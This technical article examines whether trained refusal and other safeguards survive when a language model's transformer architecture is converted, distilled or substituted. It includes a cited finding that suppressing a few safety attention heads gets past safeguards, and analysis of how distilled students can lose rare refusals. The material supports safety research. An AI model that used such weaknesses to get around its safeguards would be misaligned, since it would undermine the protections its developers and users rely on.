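# Preservation of safety properties and capabilities when a model's architecture is replaced

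## Architectures, safety properties and what it means for them to survive

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its architecture is the set of layers in the network and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers inside those layers, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Developers normally choose an architecture first and then change only the weights. But sometimes they want a different architecture for a model they have already trained, and some or all of the old weights cannot be used in the new one.

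Developers usually replace a model's architecture to reduce computation. A transformer, the design behind most language models, compares every token with all the tokens before it, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Newer designs summarize the earlier tokens in a state of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to length. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), a paper on preparing transformers for conversion to these designs, lists Jamba, MiniMax-01, Falcon-H1, Kimi Linear and the more recent Qwen3.5 among the production-scale models that use them in whole or in part. Pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so a developer who already has a good transformer would like to carry over what it learned.

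Besides building a model's skills, developers train it to decline certain requests and put other safeguards around it. Replacing the model's architecture can preserve its skills but lose some of the safeguards.

### The parts of a transformer layer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and a last step converts it into a score for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both parts take their input from the vector and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It does no processing itself,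 and they describe it as a communication channel between layers.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write the same thing as two additions. If $x$ is the residual stream at one position in the text when it enters a layer, then

$$x^{\text{attn}} = x + a, \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{attn}} + m,$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention part and $m$ the output of the feed-forward part.

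Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so attention is the transformer's token mixer, and it is the part that newer designs change. A state-space model such as Mamba mixes tokens with a recurrent scan, which updates a fixed-size state at each token. A hybrid model has both attention and state-space layers. The feed-forward part often stays the same, but a pure state-space model has none, as Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) note in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*.

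The parts of a transformer interact only through the residual stream, so an engineer can replace one token mixer with another without changing the rest of the network. The new mixer has to add roughly what the old one added to the stream, or later layers will receive input they were not trained to use.

### Three kinds of replacement

Conversion keeps more of the original model than other ways of replacing its architecture. The engineer replaces some layers of a trained model, reuses the remaining weights and retrains the result. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this to Qwen3 transformers in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*. They keep full attention in a fixed number of layers and replace it in the others with linear attention, which takes less compute. They then train the converted model to reproduce the original's output probabilities.

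Weights from the replaced layers can also be reused. *Taylor-Calibrate* describes an earlier protocol, RADLADS, that copies the four main attention matrices into the new mixer and gives standard starting values to parameters with no counterpart in the old one. However, *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026), a study of image models, found that attention weights copied into a linear-attention network could do worse than random starting values, while copying only the feed-forward weights gave most of the benefit of pretraining.

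Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and keeps only the teacher's behaviour. The student can start from random weights or from its own earlier pretraining. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a two-stage method for distilling Pythia transformers into Mamba models. DeepSeek instead used pretrained students for the six smaller models it released in January 2025, which it made by distilling its reasoning model R1 into Qwen and Llama models from other companies. A pretrained student starts with its own weights and any habits it learned in pretraining.

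Conversion can also include distillation, as in the recovery step used by Lan and colleagues. Even when the training losses are identical, conversion differs from distillation alone in how much of the old network remains when training begins.

In a substitution, the operator replaces the old network entirely with another pretrained model and keeps the surrounding system, including the prompts, tools, filters and interface. This is probably the most familiar case in practice. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that general-purpose pretrained models have become standard backbones for systems in fields as different as robotics and health care. Operators of these systems make a substitution whenever they move to a new model of a different design.

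### What may or may not survive

Task capability is the easiest thing to check, because there are many benchmarks for reasoning, recall and long documents, and an engineer can run the same ones before and after replacing the architecture.

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request that its developers trained it not to fulfil. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, usually reported as a share of a harmless test set. Bosco and Srinivasan, for example, gave their models 200 harmful prompts in each condition and had a separate model judge the answers. They measured over-refusal on 100 safe prompts worded to sound harmful. Testers need both numbers because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A model too damaged to write a coherent answer also has a rate of zero,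 so testers should report task scores alongside the other two numbers.

A model can also have tendencies that ordinary tests miss, such as a bias that appears only on certain subjects or a behaviour that only an unusual prompt triggers. It is harder to tell whether these survive a replacement, since there may be no earlier measurement to compare with. A developer would want to keep a disposition to behave honestly when nobody checks, but not a hidden fault.

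Finally, some constraints are outside the model. A safety filter may check each answer before the user sees it, or a permission system may limit which tools the model can use. Replacing the model does not change this code, but the code may still depend on the old model. For example, Bosco and Srinivasan test a detector that, in its simplest use, returns a fixed refusal whenever it fires. The detector reads the model's internal activations, so an engineer has to refit it for a new architecture. A filter that examines only the text avoids that problem, but its designers may have tuned it to the kinds of mistakes the old model made.

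### The question

After a replacement, does safety behaviour fall by more than task performance does?

A tester runs the old and new models on the same task benchmarks, harmful requests and harmless requests, then compares the changes. The changes in capability and safety can't simply be subtracted from each other, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points of attack success measure different things, and the second may matter far more to an operator. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in a different setting in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, and assessed how stable each measure is without putting the two on one scale. Averages also hide negative flips, which are cases that the old model handled but the new one fails.

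A study must therefore measure both capabilities and safety properties on the same replacement, since capability benchmarks alone don't measure safety. The old model must also have had safety behaviour before the replacement. Base models, which are pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or refuse, cannot show whether refusal survives. *Attention to Mamba* uses Pythia base models as teachers, so its recipe can show how well capability transfers from attention to Mamba, but very little about refusal.

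### Why safety might fall further

Retraining text rarely calls for a refusal. If one prompt in a thousand does, a student that never refuses but matches its teacher on every other prompt still agrees with it 99.9% of the time. Its failure to refuse will barely affect the average loss over the whole text or its score on a benchmark with no harmful requests.

Models also learn to refuse late in training. Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each a base model and its instruction-trained version. They first trained simple linear classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts. The classifiers already worked on the base models. Post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse, did not systematically improve the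 results.

They then measured how far each part's output shifts the residual stream towards words of refusal and away from words of compliance, and took the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. For the feed-forward parts, this difference rose after post-training in all 18 pairs. The median share of the positive shift that came from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. This suggests that a base model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and that post-training mostly adds the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. Retraining on general text would reinforce what the model learned in pretraining, but could leave that later step untrained.

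The usual training objectives don't include safety. Lan and colleagues train their converted models in stages, first to match the outputs of the old attention layers, then to match the old model's next-token probabilities, and finally to predict the next token in long texts. None of these objectives has a term for refusal, and the gains they report first are on long-context and recall tests, such as 2.42 points on the long-context benchmark RULER over their own earlier method. Matching the old model's probabilities could still preserve refusal if the training text contains prompts that the old model refuses, because the converted model would then learn to refuse them too. The choice of training text may therefore matter more for preserving refusal than the choice of objective.

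Conversion also raises the worry that it could remove attention heads the model's safeguards depend on. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) argues that current safety training relies too heavily on a small subset of heads, so an attack that suppresses them gets past the safeguards. A conversion removes whole attention layers. Lan and colleagues choose which layers to keep by how well the resulting model matches the original's output probabilities, and this criterion gives those heads no special protection.

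Li and colleagues found that changing the form of the input often preserved most task performance but sharply increased harmful answers, which suggests that a model can lose safety properties while keeping most of its capabilities. They did not replace the model's architecture, so this is only an analogy, but the same pattern would be a concern if the architecture were replaced.

### Why it might not

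The best reason to hope that safety properties survive conversion is that the feed-forward weights usually stay. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports experiments that transplanted one class of weights at a time between related models and counted refusals. Transplanting the feed-forward weights of one safety-trained family, RealSafe-R1-7B, produced mixtures that refused 19, 17 and 27 of 30 harmful prompts on three test sets, more than transplanting any other single class of weights did. The same transplant also led to 11 refusals of harmless prompts on one of the sets, while transplanting only the attention weights led to none.

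This agrees with Weng and colleagues on where refusal arises, and it conflicts less than it seems to with the finding about attention heads. When Weng and colleagues intervened on early attention outputs, the model's tendency to refuse shifted. When they then restored the later feed-forward outputs to their original values, much of the shift disappeared. The feed-forward layers therefore seem to produce the refusal from information that attention supplies. Conversion leaves the feed-forward layers in place but disturbs attention, so whether refusal survives depends largely on how closely the new mixer reproduces the old one's output, especially on harmful prompts.

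A distilled student or a substituted model may share no weights with the old one. The hope in these cases is that different networks trained on similar data develop similar internal representations, which Huh and colleagues proposed as a general tendency. They compared 78 image models by checking whether pairs of models placed the same items close together, and found that the more tasks a group of models could solve, the more alike its members were.

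Later work narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when two sets of representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the score expected by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing of inputs many times and counting only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled results. After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove global convergence when applied to a maximum over layers, and they consider the question open.

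Most of this work compares transformers or image models. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, included a state-space model. They ran short texts through four small transformers and one Mamba model and measured how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in two models. In the final layer, on the first of two test sets, pairs of transformers agreed 39% of the time, and pairs that included Mamba, the most different architecture, agreed 23% of the time. Both figures are well above the 0.6% expected by chance. All five were base models and none of the ten text categories consisted of harmful requests, so the result applies only to ordinary language.

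Similar representations would help more with recognising harm than with refusing it. The base models that Weng and colleagues studied already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, before post-training strengthened the step from recognising harm to refusing. Bosco and Srinivasan trace refusal to a direction in a model's activations and report that it has a shared form in transformers, state-space models, recurrent networks and hybrids. However, each model they compared had learned to refuse in its own training. Their finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to move safety tools between such models, but it leaves open whether a student that has never had safety training would pick up refusal from its teacher.

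## How distillation passes behaviour from one architecture to another

Distillation can work between different architectures because the student learns from what the teacher computes and does not need its weights. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, a network with quite different layers can have the same knowledge if it computes the same mapping. They observed that people tend to identify the knowledge with the network's weights, which makes it hard to see how it could survive a change in the network's form.

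In practice the student learns from a limited set of prompts and has to generalise to the rest. What it learns depends on which prompts the engineer chose, how much of the teacher's response the engineer recorded, and how closely training can make the student match it.

### One training step

The engineer runs the teacher on a batch of prompts. The teacher produces either text or, at each position in a text, a score (called a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The student then processes the same text, and a loss function measures the difference between the two models' outputs as a single number. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce that number, keeps the teacher's weights fixed, and repeats the process over many batches.

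A function called the softmax converts logits into probabilities. Hinton and colleagues added a temperature $T$ to it. If $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}},$$

and the student's probability $q_i$ comes from its own logits $z_i$ in the same way. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher one flattens them, so that unlikely tokens count for more. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, multiplied by $T^2$:

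$$L = T^2 \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Hinton and colleagues wrote it as a cross-entropy, which differs only by an amount that does not depend on the student. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients shrinking by roughly that factor when the temperature is raised. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the first token of the answer can only be "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "Sure". The teacher's logits for these tokens are 4, 2 and 0, and the student's are 4, 0 and 2.

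| | "Sorry" | "Unfortunately" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Student, $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| Teacher, $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

"Sorry" adds nothing to the loss, because both models give it the same probability. At $T=1$ the other two log ratios are 2 and −2, so the loss is $(0.117 - 0.016) \times 2$, about 0.20. At $T=2$ they are 1 and −1, so the sum is 0.155, and multiplying by $T^2 = 4$ gives a loss of 0.62.

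The gradient for each of the student's logits is $T(q_i - p_i)$. For "Sure" it is 0.10 at $T=1$ and 0.31 at $T=2$, so training at the higher temperature pushes that logit down about three times as hard and pushes the logit for "Unfortunately" up by the same amount. Both models rank "Sorry" first, but the correction still matters if the system samples its tokens, because the uncorrected student begins with "Sure" about 12% of the time and the teacher less than 2%.

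At very high temperatures the loss becomes a squared difference between logits, and every token in the vocabulary counts equally. A small student lacks the capacity to match all of the logits. Hinton and colleagues distilled a handwritten-digit classifier into networks of several sizes. All temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for networks with 300 or more units per layer, but temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for networks with 30 units per layer.

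### What each variant needs from the two models

| Variant | What the teacher supplies | What the pair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on sampled text | Written answers | Nothing in common |
| Matching output probabilities | Next-token probabilities | A shared vocabulary, or a mapping between vocabularies |
| Matching internal activations | Activations at chosen layers | Corresponding layers |
| On-policy distillation | Next-token probabilities on the student's text | A shared vocabulary or mapping, and a student that already writes passably |

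When trained on sampled text, a student learns to predict the teacher's answers. This works with any pair of models, even when the engineer can reach the teacher only through a paid interface. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained small Qwen and Llama models this way on 4,000 answers from larger models of the same families. However, each answer contains only one token per position and no information about the alternatives. In the example above, most answers would begin with "Sorry", and the student would need hundreds of samples to learn how rarely the teacher begins with "Sure".

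The teacher's output probabilities carry information about its behaviour at every position, but they can be compared directly with the student's only if both models divide text into the same tokens. If the vocabularies differ, "unfortunately" may be one token for the teacher and three for the student, so the positions no longer match. A mapping then has to identify the points where both models have processed the same characters and specify how to divide the probability of one teacher token among several student tokens.

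However, a model's vocabulary doesn't depend on its architecture. *Attention to Mamba* notes that Mamba's developers trained it with the same tokenizer as the Pythia transformers, so a Pythia model can teach it directly. A converted model also normally keeps its original vocabulary. Vocabulary mismatch is mainly a problem when the student is a pretrained model from another developer.

Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so engineers often keep only those of the most likely tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps the top 16. This may discard useful information. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that when a teacher is almost always confident and correct, much of what it has learned is in the ratios between very small probabilities. A refusal word to which the teacher assigns a low probability could easily fall outside the top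 16.

Internal activations are harder to match across architectures, because the engineer must decide which quantities correspond. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Bridge*, found such a correspondence between transformers and Mamba. An attention layer computes a key and a query for each token, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information the first takes from the second. A Mamba layer computes a vector $B$, which controls what the token writes into the layer's state, and a vector $C$, which controls what it reads out. Wang and colleagues trained small networks to map $B$ to the transformer teacher's key and $C$ to its query, using squared error as the loss, and discarded these networks after training.

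The method also has to pair student layers with teacher layers when the two models differ in depth. If the student has $L$ layers and the teacher has $M$, student layer $l$ learns from teacher layer $\lfloor lM/L \rfloor$. With a 12-layer student and a 24-layer teacher, for instance, student layer 3 learns from teacher layer 6.

Wang and colleagues tested this mostly on image classification with little training data. Using 1% of the ImageNet training set, a small Mamba-based model reached 11.2% accuracy without a teacher, 20.4% by matching the teacher's outputs and 27.8% with their method. With 20% of the data, accuracy was 41.5%, 42.7% and 49.4%. Performance collapsed when they inserted the transformer's attention directly into Mamba. On the full dataset, they found that prolonged alignment with the teacher could hold the student back. A student with a different architecture evidently benefits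 from some guidance about the teacher's internal workings, but may need to depart from them later.

On-policy distillation addresses a different problem. A student trained only on the teacher's text isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes, so in use one early error can lead to others. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had the student write the answers during training while the teacher supplied its probabilities at each position. Training can also include some fixed text. With T5 models, their gains over the initial student were 2.1 times those of earlier distillation methods in summarization, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

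On-policy distillation could matter for refusal. If a student begins to comply with a harmful request, on-policy training includes that partial answer and can teach the student to stop. Other variants of distillation would rarely cover this case, because a teacher that always refuses would never begin such an answer. But the teacher's scores may also be less reliable on these partial answers, since they are unlike the text it produces.

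In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) measured how often the teacher's scores pushed the student away from a correct final answer or towards an incorrect one on mathematics problems. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, a 4-billion-parameter teacher gave the wrong signal 30.6% of the time. A 235-billion-parameter teacher did so 50.6% of the time, and it gave unfavourable scores to almost everything the student wrote, whether right or wrong.

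### Behaviour the student cannot fully reproduce

Some students cannot match their teacher however long they train. A state-space model, for example, has a fixed-size state, which limits how much of a long text it can recall. *Attention to Mamba* reports that its 1-billion-parameter student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86, but still fell short on tasks that depend on recalling details from the text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text on average, and lower is better. The difference here is only about 0.01 in average loss per token.

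When an exact match is impossible, the direction of the KL divergence affects which errors remain. The loss above is the forward divergence, which weights each difference by the teacher's probability. The reverse divergence weights it by the student's:

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose that refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, and that the teacher refuses a borderline request 10% of the time and the student 0.1% of the time. The forward divergence is 0.37 and the reverse is 0.10. As the student's refusals approach zero, the forward divergence grows without limit, but the reverse levels off at about 0.105. The reverse divergence therefore adds only a small penalty when a student drops a minority behaviour altogether. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes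 the same weakness in general terms, as the reverse divergence leaving out kinds of answer that the teacher gives but the student never produces.

For a plainly harmful request, the reverse divergence is instead the larger of the two. If the teacher complies 0.1% of the time and the student 10%, the forward divergence is 0.10 and the reverse is 0.37, because the student often does something that the teacher almost never does. The reverse divergence therefore seems better for keeping firm refusals, while the forward divergence is better for keeping the teacher's mixture of answers to borderline requests. Neither helps with a kind of request that is missing from the training prompts.

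The same trade-off affects ordinary answers. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the forward divergence makes a weak student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, so some of it ends up on tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce. This can lead to false or incoherent text. The reverse divergence concentrates the student on what the teacher is likely to write, so quality is often higher but the answers vary less. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) adds that this concentration can go too far, especially when the teacher is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depended on the task, and also tried losses between the two.

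### Agreement with the teacher is different from accuracy

A student's accuracy is the share of test questions it gets right. Its fidelity is how closely it agrees with the teacher, including where the teacher is wrong. An operator who replaces a model needs fidelity wherever people rely on behaviour of the old model that no benchmark measures.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely student image classifiers matched their teachers separately from how accurate the students were. Their main measure of the match was top-1 agreement, the share of test images to which teacher and student give the same most likely label. They began with students of the same architecture as the teacher, which could in principle match it perfectly. A small network on handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset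 with 100 kinds of object, they used a group of five networks as the teacher and tried many ways of varying the training images, but the best agreement was about 86%. Some students were more accurate than a teacher of the same design, which is only possible if they disagree with it on some images.

Even 86% overstates how much the students had copied. Two accurate models agree on many items because both are right. If one scores 95% and the other 75%, they must agree on at least 70% of the test. Stanton and colleagues therefore distilled other students from an unrelated teacher and compared them with the first teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

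They traced much of the problem to optimisation. Students failed to match the teacher even on the images they trained on, and in one setting, extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised agreement only from 79% to 83%. Starting the student close to the teacher did help. When the student's starting weights were a blend with at least 37.5% of the teacher's final weights, agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100%. With 25% or less, the student settled on a worse solution.

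A student with a new architecture cannot start from such a blend, because its weights do not correspond one to one with the teacher's. A converted model may have higher fidelity than a student that starts from scratch because it reuses weights, but this extrapolates from small image networks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revises the earlier picture, finding that students that agree more with their teacher tend to gain more from distillation, although agreement still always falls short of 100%.

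In language models, a student's accuracy seems only weakly linked to its fidelity to the teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from larger models of the same families. On all six mathematics tests, the rank correlation between the student's performance and its agreement with the teacher was negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They also compared the wording of the two models' reasoning and found that students could do well without following the teacher's steps. The students differed in size, which may account for part of the pattern.

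Ding and Zhang question whether on-policy distillation needs a teacher at all. They gave the same fixed negative score to the 20% of the student's tokens that had the lowest probability when it generated them. On a mathematics competition test, this worked about as well as scoring by a real teacher. Ramesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that heavy noise in the teacher's logits cut one of the student's scores from 55.87% to 5.85%. The methods differ, so both results can hold. But because on-policy distillation can raise a student's mathematics score without much imitation of the teacher, a higher score is poor evidence that the student has learned to refuse the requests that the teacher refuses.

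Fidelity to the teacher can also be measured directly during training. *ResOPD* (2026) tracks how improbable the student's text is under the teacher model. In one mathematics run, this measure fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 per token, while under a competing method it levelled off near 0.385. Like the reverse divergence, it depends only on text the student generates, so it can miss a behaviour the student has lost.

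There is less evidence on how closely a student imitates a teacher with a different architecture. *Attention to Mamba* and Wang and colleagues mainly report perplexity and task scores, which do not measure whether the student makes the same choices as the teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares the behaviour of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, with that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose recorded sessions it was trained on. The student used all of the teacher's types of action, but its successful runs shared only 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns and its failed runs 19.3%. The difference between successful and failed runs is too small to suggest that closer imitation made the student succeed. Anthropic has not published Claude's architecture, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of changing the architecture.

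Other behaviour may still pass from teacher to student when their agreement on individual steps is low. *Imprinting* (2026) studies students from a different model family than their teacher and finds that training on correct answers to ordinary tasks can shift the students' general disposition.

### Rare behaviour and the choice of prompts

Suppose a tester runs the teacher and the student on 10,000 prompts, of which 50 are harmful, and the teacher refuses all 50. The student agrees with the teacher on 99.6% of the prompts and disagrees on 40. If the student complied with a harmful prompt in all 40 cases, it has lost 80% of the teacher's refusals.

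If the same 40 disagreements were scattered at random, on average only 0.2 of them would fall on harmful prompts, and the student would keep practically every refusal. A student whose 40 disagreements all fell on harmful prompts would keep only 10 of 50 refusals. Both would score 99.6%, so the tester can tell them apart only by reporting agreement on the harmful prompts separately.

The same proportions apply to training, so about 20 of every 4,000 prompts drawn at random from this mixture will be harmful. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest that thin coverage of this kind is one reason a student can match its teacher on ordinary measures and still be less truthful or behave less ethically. They add that a small student may favour the patterns that dominate its training data. Both explanations are plausible, but their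 experiments examine how to repair such students and do not test either explanation.

A student can sometimes learn about cases it never sees. Hinton and colleagues removed every image of the digit 3 from a student's training set and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for images of the other digits. The student recognised 87% of the 3s in the test. Most of its errors came from a general bias against answering "3", and when the researchers raised the output for "3" by a fixed amount, the student recognised 98.6%. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

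Refusal might pass in a similar way, through the small probability of refusing that a teacher assigns to harmless prompts. A student trained on sampled text would receive almost none of this information, and neither would one trained on only the teacher's top few token probabilities. The digit experiment also suggests that the student might recognise harmful requests but still refuse too seldom. The researchers chose their correction using the test set, which contained 3s. An engineer would likewise need some harmful prompts to choose the size of the student's correction.

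Adding more prompts of every kind may not be enough. When Hasan increased the teacher answers from 500 to 4,000, the average similarity in meaning between the Qwen student's answers and the teacher's rose steadily from 0.834 to 0.863. Agreement on whether to refuse or answer cautiously rose from 86.1% to 87.6%, but it was higher at 1,000 answers than at 4,000. If these rates cover all 1,000 test prompts, as they appear to, the overall gain is 15 prompts and could be chance. Hasan also tried selecting the prompts on which teacher and student disagreed most. This did no better overall than random selection that kept each category's share of the prompts, perhaps because it concentrated on unusual prompts and covered the rest less well.

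## Converting a trained transformer into a different architecture

Engineers converting a transformer can reuse weights even from the attention layers they remove, because attention is closely related mathematically to the recurrences that replace it.

### What attention costs

To process the token at position $t$, an attention head compares that token's query with the keys of all $t$ tokens so far. A text of 8,192 tokens therefore takes $8{,}192 \times 8{,}193 / 2$, or about 33.6 million, comparisons per head, and a text twice as long takes about four times as many.

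The head also has to keep every earlier key and value in memory, because later tokens will need them. In a head of width 128, each key and each value is a vector of 128 numbers, so 8,192 tokens take up $2 \times 128 \times 8{,}192 = 2{,}097{,}152$ numbers. A recurrent layer of the same width can use a single matrix of $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ numbers, however long the text is, so attention needs 128 times as much memory at 8,192 tokens. For $T$ tokens and width $d$, the ratio is $2T/d$. At width 128, the two use equal memory at 64 tokens, and attention needs 2,048 times as much at 131,072 tokens.

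The practical gain from conversion depends on the length of the texts and how many the model processes at once. *Attention to Mamba* compares a Pythia transformer of 1 billion parameters with its converted version on a single GPU. With a text of 16,000 tokens, the transformer's stored keys and values took 2,048 mebibytes of memory and the converted model's state took 32. The transformer was still faster on one text at a time, producing 54 tokens per second against 25. But the converted model could fit more texts into memory at once, and with the best batch size for each model, it produced 8.5 times as many tokens per second as the transformer at 16,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it produced only two thirds as many, so a developer whose users write short prompts has little reason to convert.

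### From attention to a recurrence

Let $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ be the query, key and value at position $t$. Each is the residual stream vector at that position multiplied by one of three weight matrices. The output of an attention head is

$$o_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r=1}^{t} e^{q_t^\top k_r/\sqrt{d}}}\; v_s .$$

The fraction is a softmax over the match scores $q_t^\top k_s$. The softmax exponentiates each key's product with the query, so the head cannot add up the keys before the query is available.

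Now drop the softmax and the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$. The weight on each value becomes the plain product $q_t^\top k_s$. The query is the same in every term of the sum, so it can come out in front:

$$o_t^\top = \sum_{s=1}^{t} (q_t^\top k_s)\, v_s^\top = q_t^\top \sum_{s=1}^{t} k_s v_s^\top = q_t^\top S_t .$$

The sum $S_t$ is a matrix of $d \times d$ numbers, and each new token simply adds to it:

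$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top .$$

The head can add each token to $S_t$ and then discard its key and value. A state-space layer such as Mamba has nearly the same form:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t .$$

If $A_t$ leaves the state unchanged, the two computations are the same, with the key replacing $B$, the value replacing $x$ and the query replacing $C$. The transformer's key, value and query matrices can therefore be used as starting weights for the new layer. The transformer has no trained weights corresponding to $A$, which controls how quickly the state fades.

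### What happens to exact recall

Take a head of width 2. The first token has key $(1, 0)$ and value $(3, 5)$, and the second has key $(0, 1)$ and value $(2, 7)$. The state is then

$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 5 \\ 2 & 7 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a query of $(1, 0)$ returns $(3, 5)$, exactly the first value. A third token arrives with key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value $(10, 0)$. It adds 6 to the top left entry and 8 to the bottom left one, and the same query now returns $(9, 5)$. The first value is no longer recoverable with that query.

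Softmax attention can avoid this interference by using a longer query. With the query $(20, 0)$ and no scaling, the three match scores are 20, 0 and 12, so the first token gets 99.97% of the weight and the output is $(3.002, 4.998)$. In the recurrence, making the query 20 times as long only makes the output 20 times as large. The recurrence can't avoid interference in long texts, because a head of width 128 can have at most 128 keys at right angles to one another.

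Fading is a second problem. If the state loses 0.1% at each token, a token 1,000 positions back keeps 37% of its original contribution, and one 8,000 positions back keeps 0.03%. Ro, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in *On-the-Fly Adaptive Distillation of Transformer to Dual-State Linear Attention*. They trained gated linear attention, a recurrence with a learned rate of forgetting, to imitate the attention layers of Llama2-7B on a billion tokens. In 16 texts of 4,096 tokens, many of the transformer's heads spread their weight over the early and middle parts, while the recurrent layers concentrated theirs on the last few tokens.

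Their remedy is to keep two states. One starts out forgetting almost nothing, the other favours recent text, and a loss term discourages the two from forgetting in the same way. A bias towards recent text could itself be a safety problem, since developers often put a system's rules at the start of the conversation. Recall tests would detect part of this problem, but a model may be able to repeat a rule and still fail to follow it.

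### Reusing the attention weights

Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024) note in *The Mamba in the Llama* that simply deleting the softmax gives poor results, so they used the softmax-free form as a starting point for further training. They converted two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by copying the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention layer into a Mamba layer. They added a newly learned $A$ and a small network that sets how strongly each token updates the state, and they enlarged the state to compensate for removing the softmax. Replacing the layers in steps worked best, so they first kept every second attention layer, trained the model, and then kept only every fourth.

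Training had three stages and used 20 billion tokens. In the first, the converted model learned to reproduce the original model's answers to a collection of prompts and, with a smaller weight in the loss, the original's token probabilities. The researchers froze the feed-forward weights in this stage because they assumed that these weights hold most of the model's knowledge. In the second, they trained all the weights on public instruction datasets. In the third, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones more probable relative to a reference model, in this case the original. Training each hybrid took less than five days on eight GPUs.

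The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Mamba-2 layers. MT-Bench scores conversational answers out of 10. AlpacaEval is the percentage of answers that a judge model rates above GPT-4's, corrected for length. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. Dashes mark missing scores.

| Attention layers kept | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
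|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the original) | 8.00 | 22.90 | – | – |
| 50% | 7.32 | 26.78 | 79.47 | 59.36 |
| 25% | 6.74 | 22.75 | 77.70 | 38.13 |
| 12.5% | 6.48 | 20.25 | 73.14 | 35.03 |
| None | 5.64 | 14.49 | 70.75 | – |

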